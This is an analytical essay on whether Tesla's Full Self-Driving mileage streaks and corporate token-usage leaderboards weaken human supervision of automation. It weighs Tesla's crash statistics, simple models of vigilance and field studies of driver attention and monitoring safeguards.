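Ranking developers by volume discourages them from checking edits, whereas a streak discourages a driver from intervening. Rejecting a bad edit doesn't lower a developer's place on a token leaderboard, but finding out that it is bad takes perhaps half an hour that could have gone on another task. Suppose that *L* is 1,000, that the effort of careful reading counts as 1, and that the task not started would have been worth 3. The chance of an edit being bad that justifies reading it carefully then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250. A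 developer who puts that chance at 1 in 500 would now skim an edit that they would previously have read carefully.

If an employer pays by the number of changes merged, or sets a high acceptance rate as a target, rejecting a change also counts against the developer. The developer's position is then closer to that of Cook's driver, who sees the fault and has a reason to ignore it.

The form of the reward also matters. Under a minimum spend like the one at Salesforce, *s* falls to zero once the developer reaches the minimum, and the developer has no further reason to hurry. A leaderboard keeps rewarding extra usage because colleagues keep increasing theirs.

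Developers may also estimate a low *L* because many faults can be reversed, and because a fault may surface months later, after a second reviewer has also approved the change. Both reasons make it easier to skip a careful read, with or without a ranking. However, all of this is deduced from the model, and only records of how developers review code can show whether they behave this way.

### Would anyone crash for a badge?

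The best reply to Cook is that no sane driver would put a score ahead of safety. Supporters of Tesla's 2021 Safety Score made this argument after one owner said he was raising his score by "not braking for the cyclist who crossed against the red", a remark that Vice took at face value. CleanTechnica's *I’d Bet Tesla’s “Safety Score” Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021) answered that people were treating jokes about the score as serious questions. It argues that nobody will hit a person or an animal to avoid a small deduction, and that a collision would surely lower the score more than braking would.

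When the danger is obvious, the formula supports this reply. If a cyclist is in front of the car and the driver puts the chance of a crash at 1 in 10, doing nothing has an expected loss of 10,000. The driver would hesitate only if the streak were worth that much, and a streak worth 9, or even 200, is far below it.

Most takeovers are less clear-cut, such as when the car enters a junction a little early, or drifts towards the edge of its lane and may correct itself. CleanTechnica's article repeats a second-hand story about someone driving manually who ran a stop sign to avoid braking. The writer found this believable if the road was empty. So a driver who would never hit a cyclist for points might still break a traffic law to gain points when the risk looked small.

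Ambiguous situations can also become obvious ones, and a higher threshold then delays the driver's reaction. Suppose a car starts to drift towards a barrier, and the driver's perceived chance of a crash is 1 in 100,000 at first and grows tenfold every second. A driver with no streak reacts almost at once. One with a 900-mile streak and a threshold of 1 in 10,000 reacts a second later, after a car at 60 miles an hour has travelled another 88 feet. Both react well before the danger reaches 1 in 10, about four seconds in, and both could truthfully say that they would never risk a crash for a badge. Whether the lost second matters depends on how much room is left, and it does little harm in a car moving slowly around a parking lot.

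How highly people value a streak is an open question, but record attempts suggest how high that value can go. After Roy's team left a member behind at a rest stop, the others made a 90-minute detour to collect him without disengaging the system. If an ordinary takeover causes about five seconds of inconvenience, they accepted roughly a thousand times that to keep the streak intact. With *s* at 1,000, the formula gives a threshold of about 1 in 100.

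That figure holds only if people trade safety for a streak as readily as they trade time, and Moss's first long streak suggests that they may not. DIY Wrap Club, a vendor's blog, reports that a counter on his screen became "a quiet dare". Tesla's display at the time compared automated with manual miles, but it could still serve as a streak counter for a man who never drove manually. Moss avoided border checkpoints, where he would have had to disengage, and added miles to his route rather than risk a reset. When he visited a test track, his host brought a charger to the car because, in a post quoted by the newsletter AGI Friday, "we didn't want to risk any non-FSD mileage". All of these precautions meant giving up time or convenience, but according to the blog, he would have given up the streak without hesitation if safety had required it.

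Some of what drivers do to protect a score or streak may even reduce risk. InsideEVs' *It's Not Just You* mentions owners who avoided certain roads, traffic patterns and times of day to keep their Safety Score up. A driver who does the same for a streak meets fewer hard situations, but the count then makes the system look better than it is.

Moss and Roy both drove into snow in January. Club Alfa's *20000 Miles Zero Human Touches* recounts that Moss took over and gave up his first long streak. Roy's team ran into snow squalls in the Northeast and let the car keep driving. "CRAZIEST events in snow - but FSD did it!" Roy texted Hurd. The roads and storms were different, and perhaps the men's nerves were too, so the contrast cannot show how a streak affects judgement. Both drives also took place four months before the live count appeared.

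## The case that encouraging use is safe and useful

A defender of the counters can accept Chuck Cook's point that some drivers will brake a little later to protect a streak. Road safety depends on the total number of crashes, and a reward that moves miles from manual to supervised driving could lower that total even if it makes some drivers supervise slightly less well. Tesla is confident that supervised miles are safer. On the April 2026 earnings call, Elon Musk told analysts that with version 14 "we're significantly safer than a human" (Alvarez, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, 2026).

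Tesla told investors in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that owners could now view and share their statistics, "making FSD (Supervised) more social and interactive". Because this reason for the counters does not concern safety, the safety argument for streaks and badges has to draw on Tesla's figures for the system as a whole, which do not measure the effect of either.

### Crash rates with and without the system

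The most detailed figures appear in Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier prepared to win approval for the system in Europe. They cover major collisions, in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys, in North America from January to October 2025. Tesla compares supervised cars with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. A crash counts as supervised if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver took over at the last moment.

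| Type of road | Manual, major collisions per million miles | Supervised, major collisions per million miles | Supervised rate divided by manual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 | 0.118 | 0.55 |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 0.459 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector (busier town streets) | 0.760 | 0.383 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 0.999 | 0.597 | 0.60 |

At these rates, supervised cars would have 0.26 major collisions per million miles on the mix of roads where people drive Teslas by hand, compared with 0.51 for manually driven cars. Suppose a million owners each drive 12,000 miles a year. If a reward persuaded them to use the system for another tenth of those miles, they would have about 290 fewer major collisions a year. If that is right, a streak is a very cheap safety measure, and anyone who wants Tesla to remove it should have to show that it causes at least as many crashes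 as it prevents.

*Tesla Reveals Supervised FSD Has Driven Over 8.2 Billion Miles* (Shaikh, 2026) reports Tesla's best-known claim, that the system has seven times fewer major collisions. This claim uses a different baseline. Tesla's published method compares the system with both an estimate for the average American vehicle and Tesla's own manually driven cars. Part of the gap with the average vehicle comes from the car itself. In the dossier, manually driven Teslas with active safety features have between a third and a half as many major collisions per mile as older Teslas without them, and an owner who ignores the streak still has those features. The comparison with manually driven Teslas is therefore the relevant one for judging a nudge to use the system, and Tesla also calls it the most direct. The company considers the benefit "clear and undeniable".

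In the dossier, Tesla is more cautious and describes the results as observational associations rather than causal estimates, because owners choose when to use the system and the company could not adjust for weather, traffic or time of day.

### How much vigilance a nudge can cost

Whether a nudge prevents crashes overall depends on how large the system's advantage is and how much vigilance the nudge costs. Let *m* be the crash rate per mile of manual driving and *r* the rate of supervised driving. A nudge raises the supervised share of miles from *u* to *u + d*, and lower vigilance raises *r* by a fraction *v*. Before the nudge, the driver's overall crash rate is

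*(1 − u)m + ur*

and afterwards it is

*(1 − u − d)m + (u + d)r(1 + v)*

The second figure is lower than the first only if

*v < d(m − r) / ((u + d)r)*

The numerator is the number of crashes the driver avoids by moving miles to the system. The denominator covers all supervised miles, because a driver who becomes less vigilant is less vigilant on both the old supervised miles and the new ones.

The result is sensitive to *r* and to lapses in vigilance. In an illustrative case, *m* is 1 and the nudge raises use from 40% to 50%. If *r* is 0.5, the overall crash rate falls from 0.80 to 0.75 as long as vigilance holds, but the benefit disappears if lapses raise the supervised crash rate by 20%. If *r* is 0.9, the overall rate falls only from 0.96 to 0.95, and a rise of about 2% in the supervised rate eliminates the benefit.

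A 2% rise in major collisions would be very hard to detect. Tesla's ten months of data contain 382 of them with the system on, and a count of that size typically varies by about 5% by chance alone.

The driver's starting point matters just as much:

| Use before and after the nudge | Largest tolerable rise in supervised crashes if *r* = 0.5 | Largest tolerable rise if *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | 100% | 11% |
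| 40% to 50% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 90% to 95% | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| 100%, no change | 0% | 0% |

The argument is strongest when a reward persuades someone who never uses the system to try it, and weakest for heavy users, who are the most likely to have long streaks. Tom Blomfield, with his 96% use, had almost no manual miles left to convert. A badge at 5,000 miles can prevent crashes for a driver like him only if he would otherwise have gone back to driving manually. A streak of days suits Tesla's argument better than a streak of miles, since an occasional user can keep it going with one short trip a day.

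The formula also assumes that the added miles resemble the ones the driver already supervises, but they may be harder for the system. An owner with good judgement switches the system on where it drives well, so the remaining manual miles include the junctions and roadworks where the owner has doubts about it. If the system is no safer than the owner on those miles, using it there prevents no crashes, even if it is safer on average. Some owners, though, drive by hand out of habit, or late at night when they are tired, and the system might help more than average on those trips.

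If use rises from 40% to 50% of driving, Tesla's own ratios of supervised to manual crash rates imply that the supervised rate could rise by 45% on arterial roads, 20% on urban collectors, 16% on highways and 13% on local roads before total crashes increased. A streak would have to damage supervision badly to cause increases that large. But if the true ratio is 0.75, because owners tend to use the system on easier drives, the margin shrinks to under 7%, and at a ratio of 1 there is no margin. The case for encouraging use therefore depends on the size of the safety advantage, which critics of Tesla's crash statistics dispute.

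### Tesla's evidence that drivers stay careful

The crash rates already include the lapses of ordinary owners, so *v* covers only the extra lapses that a reward causes. Tesla has some evidence that heavier use has not led to more crashes. From 2024 to 2025, miles driven on the system grew about 4.5 times and drivers disengaged it less often, but the rate of major collisions fell by 40% to 43% on each type of road except highways. Tesla concludes that the system is "becoming safer even as drivers rely on it more".

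Only the fall on urban collector roads is statistically clear. The rate on highways rose by 17%, which could be due to chance. Tesla also released a major new version of the software at the end of 2024, and better software could hide worse supervision. If the new version alone had halved crashes and drivers' lapses had then raised that lower number by 14%, the result would be the same 43% fall. Much of the growth in miles may have come from new users, in which case it does not show that individual drivers came to rely on the system more.

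Tesla reports two further measures as evidence against complacency. On highways, its driver monitoring detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with the system on and 1.34 when people drove by hand, and a less tired driver should be better able to take over. Tesla also tracked where its European engineering drivers looked before 28,307 lane changes. Before moving right, they made at least one relevant check 91.8% of the time when supervising the system and 81.4% when driving themselves. However, these were Tesla's own test drivers, a glance at the car's screen counted as a check, and neither the fatigue data nor the gaze data measures hesitation.

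The collision and fatigue figures concern the automation and predate the live mileage count. They also depend partly on the driver. Tesla attributes its low collision rates in part to drivers' ability to take over and to the monitoring that keeps them engaged. If a counter made drivers slower to take over, it would weaken one cause of the safety record that Tesla cites to justify encouraging more use.

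### A long streak as evidence of reliability

Advocates can also defend the live mileage count as useful information. To avoid complacency, a supervisor needs some idea of how often the system fails, and a fleet average is a poor guide to one person's commute. A driver whose count never gets past 12 miles has good reason to watch closely. The newsletter Tesletter's *Issue 410* described the count as a way to give drivers better real-time feedback, but noted testers' fears that it could encourage risky behaviour. When Tesla publicized David Moss's drive across the country, it treated his first long streak as evidence of how reliable the system is.

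However, the length of a streak also depends on how readily the driver steps in. Suppose a car makes an error that calls for a takeover once every 500 miles, and leave aside resets caused by parking and gates. A driver who steps in every time will average 500 miles between resets. One who lets half the errors pass will average 1,000 miles in the same car. If *f* is the number of such errors per mile and *h* the share of them to which the driver responds, then

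*average streak = 1 / (f × h)*

The count measures the car's reliability only when *h* is 1, meaning that the driver intervenes whenever they should. It can also lead the driver to let *h* fall. A driver who reads 1,000 miles as proof that the car has improved may relax and respond to only a quarter of its errors. The average then rises to 2,000 miles, which looks like more proof. Moss's 20,000-mile run likewise reflects both the car's reliability and his tolerance of the potholes and wrong turns that SlashGear described.

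Alvarez records that Ashok Elluswamy told analysts in April that before Tesla expands its Robotaxi service, it looks at interventions and simulates what would have happened without them. This lets engineers separate necessary takeovers from needless ones, but it can't identify takeovers that should have happened and did not. Owners see a raw count, which Tesla has not adjusted for needless or missed takeovers.

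Even with a perfect supervisor, a streak is too short to show whether the car is safe. By a standard statistical rule, someone who sees no failures in *n* miles can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in *n*. A clean run of 900 miles is therefore compatible with a serious error every 300 miles, and Moss's 20,000 miles are compatible with one every 6,700. Tesla reports that its manually driven cars go about two million miles between major collisions. An owner can learn from the count that the car usually manages the commute without help, but not whether it drives more safely than they do.

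### Learning where the system fails

Experience might make up for some of this. A driver who uses the system every day learns which junction it enters too early and can watch more closely there, whereas a newcomer has to be wary everywhere. Rewards that keep people using the system through the first few weeks could therefore make them better supervisors. Tesla's spring app included tutorials alongside its statistics, according to a summary of the company's quarterly highlights that MyToken reposted.

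This argument works best for frequent, mild faults. At Fred Lambert's rate, a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year on the system would have about six critical interventions to learn from, possibly all in different places. In between, the driver mostly learns that the system works. On the April call, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said of his own routine, "I press a button and it just goes." He offered this as a reason why customers were driving longer on the system and fewer were cancelling. It is good evidence that people like the product, but weaker evidence that they know its faults.

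Software updates also make what drivers have learned about the system unreliable. Musk said on the same call that version 15 would be a complete overhaul of the software's architecture. Drivers who had learned how version 14 behaves would then have to relearn some of it, possibly while a long streak on the screen encouraged them to trust the system. The mileage count also discourages drivers from practising takeovers, which is useful and which Tesla recommends, because taking over while the car is driving itself ends the streak.

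### Token leaderboards and reluctant developers

In software, the case for encouraging use is based more on learning and output than on safety. An agent that makes as many mistakes as a developer could still be worth using if it got much more done and reviewers caught enough of the mistakes. But developers have to find out which jobs it does well, and many are reluctant to start. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (industry slang for pushing token use as high as possible), reports that about 30% of developers trust AI output only a little or not at all. Conaway writes for DORA, a research programme that has studied software teams for over a decade.

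Conaway argues that usage leaderboards give hesitant developers a low-stakes reason to experiment, since a team cannot benefit from a tool its members never open. Conaway also credits leaderboards with helping managers find the people who have worked out the best ways to use agents and could teach their colleagues. In the IBM explainer *What is tokenmaxxing?*, Bergmann (2026) adds that a company that gets thousands of employees experimenting may discover a valuable use for AI before its rivals do.

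Executives have made stronger claims. In his remark about engineers who use too few tokens, Jensen Huang treated low spending as a sign of wasted talent. Bergmann points out that Nvidia profits when companies follow this advice, though Huang may also believe it. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, said that one of its top engineers spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and had supposedly increased his output tenfold. The Decoder noted in its report on Meta's leaderboard that nobody had published hard numbers to support such claims. The engineer may already have been unusually productive, so his results don't show what an average colleague would achieve with the same spending.

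Conaway concludes that the drawbacks of token leaderboards largely outweigh their benefits. Developers can climb a ranking by running agents on nonsense projects. Conaway considers it likely that developers with a reason to maximize output will become more willing to accept poor code without rigorous review, but does not report measurements of reviews. Leaderboards can also make people fear for their jobs, and DORA had heard of developers hiding their best prompts and methods from colleagues to stay ahead. Hiding them defeats one of the main purposes of a leaderboard, which is to identify the best users so that others can learn from them.

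DORA accepts some usage metrics. Conaway calls individual scores harmful and company-wide totals meaningless, but suggests looking at token use by team, application or type of task. Companies could compare those figures with measures of results, such as the cost of each accepted change and how much code needs reworking.

The adoption argument, like Tesla's, applies mainly to people who use the automation little or not at all. But Meta's leaderboard listed only about 0.3% of the employees it tracked, so a sceptical developer trying an agent for the first time had no realistic chance of appearing on it. The people it listed hardly needed persuading to use AI. Salesforce's minimum spend fits the argument better because it puts pressure on people who have barely started.

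According to Bergmann, the fashion for usage rankings peaked in the spring and was fading by September 2026. Advocates could call that a success if the rankings had got reluctant developers started and were no longer needed. Bergmann instead blames inflated usage figures, runaway bills and the burden on experienced engineers, who had to review and clean up AI-generated code from colleagues with no software background.

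## The case that attention fades with or without a counter

Researchers were describing inattentive supervisors decades before Tesla showed anyone a streak, and they attributed the inattention to the job of supervising. Critics and defenders of the counters both assume that the counters change how people drive, but if the researchers are right, a driver who never opens the Self-Driving app will become about as inattentive as one who checks it every morning. A company that wanted attentive drivers would then do better to improve its driver monitoring than to remove the streak. None of the people studied had a streak, badge or ranking to protect, so the findings concern automation in general and, in a few places, heavier use.

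### An operator with little to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants with examples from aircraft cockpits, is the classic statement of the problem. Engineers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that people are poorly placed to do either.

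Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens. This vigilance decrement is an effect of time on task. Operators also become complacent and stop checking a system properly because it has worked acceptably for a long time.

Taking over is hard for other reasons. Manual skills fade without practice. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, and some plant operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to build one. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on much less information. An automatic system can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. For example, a car might steer against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre, so the driver doesn't notice the problem until late.

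Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most investment in training that person. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that rely on technology, found that machines had become faster and more reliable but "the ironies are still there".

The half-hour limit does not fully apply to driving, because a driver sees plenty happening through the windscreen and only the system's failures are rare. Still, at Fred Lambert's estimate of 30 to 40 hours between critical interventions, a driver sits through 60 to 80 half-hours for each one. Bainbridge's point about neglecting a machine that has long worked applies more directly to a driver whose car handles the same commute every day.

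### When the machine is always the same

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this neglect in a laboratory. Forty people used a computer flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine detected malfunctions but missed some. In one condition, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. In the other, that share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

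After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. The combination of steady reliability and time on task reduced their attention. People seem to check less when nothing in a machine's performance prompts them to look again. This doesn't apply only to good machines, since the constant condition included a routine that was steadily poor.

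In another version of the experiment, participants only had to monitor, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This counts against a strong reading of Bainbridge, since people could evidently watch well for half an hour, at least when failures were frequent enough to occur within a short session.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. By that account, a driver who only watches the road should be less prone to complacency. But when a car steers itself, its driver can create a competing task at any moment by picking up a phone or a sandwich. A developer who starts another job while an agent works does much the same.

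### A month with a car that steers

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road-safety body funded by insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to measure how often drivers take up such tasks. They lent volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks and recorded them on camera. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also steers.

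*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed ten volunteers. The longer they used Pilot Assist, which steers as well as controlling speed, the more likely they were to disengage by handling electronics or taking both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, which doesn't steer, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

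The headline figures from this trial need to be read with caution. IIHS found errors in how analysts had coded the video and corrected the results in a notice added to its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). According to the notice, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month of Pilot Assist as at the beginning. In a later analysis of the same group, however, the odds of having both hands off the wheel in the last two weeks were about 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. The odds with Pilot Assist rose about tenfold from the first two weeks to the last two. Both ratios are also based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten volunteers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of about an hour of Pilot Assist use, or less than four minutes.

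The later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), added 19 drivers to the original ten and grouped all 29 by the version of Volvo's software in the car. The table shows the share of highway driving time each group spent on distracting activities such as eating, grooming, or handling a phone or the car's controls.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
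|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand, but by the second half of the month their distraction with the system had more than tripled. This is consistent with trust growing with experience. However, group B's 24.7% comes from only about 36 minutes of driving shared among ten people, and the rise in group A's overall distraction could be due to chance.

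The average may also have risen partly because careful drivers stopped using the system. Reagan and colleagues raised this possibility after the first study. Suppose half the drivers spend 5% of their time on other things and the other half spend 20%. If everyone uses the system equally, the average is 12.5%. If the careful half stop using it, the average rises to 20%, although no driver has become less attentive.

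In group C, by contrast, drivers spent about a third of their Pilot Assist time on distracting activities from the start, so their attention did not fade over the month. They also used the system for 35% of their highway time, compared with 7% in group A and 10% in group B.

Several things could explain this. The researchers had recruited people who drove more on highways, the software was newer, and the training had changed. Group C's introduction stressed the benefits of the systems, whereas the other groups had heard mainly about where the systems work and their limits. The training is the most interesting difference for the dispute about counters, because a talk about benefits mildly encourages people to use the system, and the people who heard it used the system more and were more distracted. But the study cannot separate the effect of the talk from the effects of the other differences,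 and group C was also somewhat more distracted when driving by hand.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, appeared in September 2025, but the drives took place between 2016 and 2019. Pilot Assist kept the car in its lane on a highway but could not take a driver across town, and it gave drivers far more reason to stay alert than Tesla's current system does.

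### Where drivers look and how hard they work

Glance studies find a similar difference between automated and manual driving. Reagan and colleagues cite several field studies, including one of Tesla drivers, in which people spent more time looking down or inside the car when using partial automation. They also describe a 2023 study by Schwarz and colleagues in which drivers took up other activities and then failed to recover from an unexpected fault, even though the researchers had told them to watch for one.

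Studies of mental workload complicate this case. A bored supervisor should show a low workload, which researchers can look for by recording brain activity or timing a driver's responses to a signal. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) describes a trial that used both methods with 30 drivers, who then took a Level 2 car home for six to eight weeks of commuting. McDonnell and colleagues, whose work Reagan and colleagues summarize, similarly retested drivers after six weeks of practice. The drivers' workload was higher with the automation on than when they drove by hand. With the automation on, it fell between the first and last tests only on simple stretches of interstate.

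Supervising a car can therefore remain demanding for weeks, and experience may lower the effort mainly on easy roads. Tesla's system also drives in towns, where a supervisor has more to look at. High workload counts against the idea that everyone who supervises a car soon gets bored, but it does not prove that supervision is good, since a driver can work hard and still miss something.

### An expert's account of his own lapses

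Fred Lambert described growing complacent in Electrek. His is a single personal account without measurements, and he was already a critic of Tesla's marketing. It is still useful because he knew the danger better than most drivers and was watching for it.

Lambert had corrected dangerous mistakes by Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, and by Full Self-Driving too many times to count. The frequent mistakes kept him watching. After a few weeks of driving daily with version 14 of Full Self-Driving, he was often covering hundreds of miles without needing to intervene. "I find myself becoming more complacent," he wrote. "And I don't like it." He attributes the change to the system's reliability and does not mention a count on his own screen. He also argues that expertise gives no protection, citing Raffi Krikorian, a former head of Uber's self-driving division, who crashed his Tesla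 when the system failed in a turn.

Lambert believes that the system becomes more dangerous as it improves, which can happen only if attention falls faster than failures do. He supposes for argument's sake that version 14 is three times better than its predecessors. If that means a third as many critical moments per mile, drivers will miss more of these moments in total only if their chance of missing each one more than triples. A driver who used to miss one in ten would have to miss more than three in ten. Lambert's account makes a decline in attention believable, but it is one man's impression and cannot show how large the decline is.

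His article also gives a reason to doubt that attention fades only because the system is reliable. When someone asked Elon Musk whether drivers could text while using it, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every American state. If messages like this one make drivers relax, celebrating unbroken miles could too.

### What reminders achieve

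People who blame reliability for fading attention usually want better driver monitoring. When a car detects that its driver is inattentive, it typically issues a reminder, escalates it if the driver does not respond, and finally slows down or blocks further use of the system. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how drivers adapt to this sequence by lending 14 people with no experience of partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through sensors in the steering wheel.

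The volunteers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders. All but 72 ended at the first stage, a silent message on the screen. Sixteen escalated to a lockout, in which the car slowed and Autopilot stayed unavailable for the rest of the trip.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
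| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Over the month, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned the warning sequence and responded before it became unpleasant. But in the seconds around the first-stage reminders, the share of time they spent looking away from the road and the share they spent doing other things each rose by about nine percentage points between the first week and the last. Mueller and colleagues conclude that lapses became shorter and more frequent.

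Shorter lapses can be safer even if they add up to the same amount of time. Suppose a driver has four seconds to look up after a hazard appears. A driver who looks away once a minute for ten seconds will look up too late if the hazard appears in the first six of those seconds, which is a one-in-ten chance. A driver who looks away five times a minute for two seconds each time is inattentive for as long but always looks up in time.

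However, a driver who looks back in time may still not be ready. According to research Lambert cites, drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally after an automated system hands back control. If people need that long even after a brief glance, a driver who looks away five times a minute spends 25 to 40 seconds of each minute re-engaging. After subtracting the glances themselves, that leaves only 10 to 25 seconds of full engagement. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) acknowledges that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is worth little.

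The trial has other limits. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. About half of the reminders went to people who already had a hand on the wheel, so the number of reminders is only a rough measure of inattention. The researchers examined only the seconds around each reminder, not whole trips, and they do not know whether behaviour had settled by the fourth week. The fall in escalated warnings was statistically clear only in the fourth week, the last of the trial.

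The reminders also led many drivers to look away from the road to read them on the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder, 56% while it was showing and 74% afterwards. Tesla's live mileage count appears on the main screen too, so it could also draw glances, although drivers do not have to respond to it.

Lockouts may have done more than reminders to stop long lapses. According to Mueller and colleagues, regular users of these systems find reminders only mildly annoying but strongly dislike losing the feature. Three of the four locked-out drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on, so they evidently still wanted to use it. Tesla's strikeouts now apply the same principle over a longer period. Tesla also uses a camera to check where drivers are looking, so we can't judge how well its current monitoring works from the 2020 car's results.

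### How good the safeguards are

IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that none of the 14 systems tested earned the top rating of good. Lexus Teammate was rated acceptable, two systems were marginal, and 11 were poor, including both Tesla systems.

The ratings cover several kinds of safeguard:

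- Driver monitoring should detect whether the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to steer. None of the 14 systems met every requirement, although Ford's came close.
- Reminders should use two kinds of signal, such as sound and a visual warning, within ten seconds of a lapse. Before 20 seconds have passed, the car should add a third kind of signal or begin slowing down. Lexus Teammate, two Ford systems and General Motors' Super Cruise met these requirements, and Full Self-Driving came close.
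- If the driver still does not respond, the car should start to slow within 35 seconds, call for help and refuse to restart the automation on that drive. Only the General Motors system did all of this.

IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* rates the 2023 beta version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving as poor overall and poor at monitoring the driver, but acceptable in its reminders and emergency procedures. The car was bad at detecting lapses in attention but reacted fairly well once it detected one. The rating is a poor guide to the cars on sale now, because the software predates Tesla's December 2023 recall of about two million cars, which was meant to strengthen its checks on attention. Tesla has also changed its monitoring several times since then.

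Even a system that met every requirement would let a car travel a long way while the driver wasn't watching. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers 880 feet in ten seconds and more than half a mile in 35. Lexus Teammate gave its first alert after four seconds, much sooner than the standard requires, but a car at that speed would still have covered about 350 feet by then. Monitoring of this kind can end a long lapse, but it cannot guarantee that the driver is watching when something goes wrong.

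Driver monitoring also cannot detect what the driver has noticed. Mueller and colleagues point out that no car on the market can tell what a driver is thinking, so it has to infer engagement from eyes and hands. Bainbridge described an older version of this weakness in industrial plants, where managers used to make operators keep a written log so that they would look at their instruments, but operators could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

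### Drivers who fall asleep

Sleep should be one of the easier lapses to detect, because it lasts longer than a glance and the driver's eyes are closed. In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep. Shepardson (2026), in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, reported that the letter cited 43 videos found by NBC News, 17 from 2026. Krishnamoorthi asked whether the federal road-safety agency had evaluated Tesla's safeguards, and wanted it to ensure that nobody encouraged drivers to place "dangerous levels of reliance" on systems that need their full attention.

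The videos cannot show how often drivers fall asleep, because people film and share what is striking, some clips may be staged, and a clip shot from another car may not reveal whether the system was on. There are 17 videos from about the first eight months of 2026 and 26 from all earlier years, but the higher rate could reflect more cars on the road or more people looking out for sleepers. People also fall asleep while driving by hand, and Tesla's own figures show fewer signs of fatigue on highways with the system on. But if even a few of the videos are genuine and recent, Tesla's monitoring does not reliably stop a lapse that is both long and visible.

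In Shepardson's account, the letter is about safeguards and reliance and does not single out streaks. But Krishnamoorthi's worry about encouragement could apply to streaks, and critics of the counters make a similar argument.

### If both causes are at work

Critics can accept all of this evidence and still object to the counters. If attention fades as people use a system more, then rewarding more use will make attention fade further. The counters would then add to the loss of attention caused by the system's reliability, and that existing loss would not excuse them.

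An invented example shows how the effects could combine. A driver covers 12,000 miles a year, and the system makes a critical error every 2,000 miles. At first the driver uses it for half of those miles and fails to notice 10% of critical errors. A reward then raises use to 95%. The extra use may make the driver less attentive, so they fail to notice 15% of errors. A streak may also make them hesitate too long over 5% of the errors they do notice.

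| Effects of the reward | Critical errors a year | Errors missed or handled too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| More use | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| More use and less attention | 5.7 | 0.86 |
| More use, less attention and some hesitation | 5.7 | 1.10 |

The table leaves out the crashes that the driver avoids by driving less by hand, which Tesla's defenders would want to subtract. It also assumes that attention keeps falling as use increases, but the evidence from field studies is mixed. Groups A and B in the Volvo trial became more distracted over the month, while group C, which used Pilot Assist the most, was about as distracted at the end as at the start. If attention soon stops falling, a reward may speed up the decline in new owners without making experienced owners, who may already use the system for nearly every trip, much less attentive.

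Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift to keep their skills up, and a mileage streak also discourages this.

Those who see the counters as a side issue are probably right that automation alone can cause large lapses in attention, since drivers in the Volvo and Autopilot trials had lapses without a counter. But a smaller cause may still be worth removing if it is easier to fix. Tesla could hide a number on a screen far more easily than it could build a camera that recognizes whether a driver has noticed a hazard.

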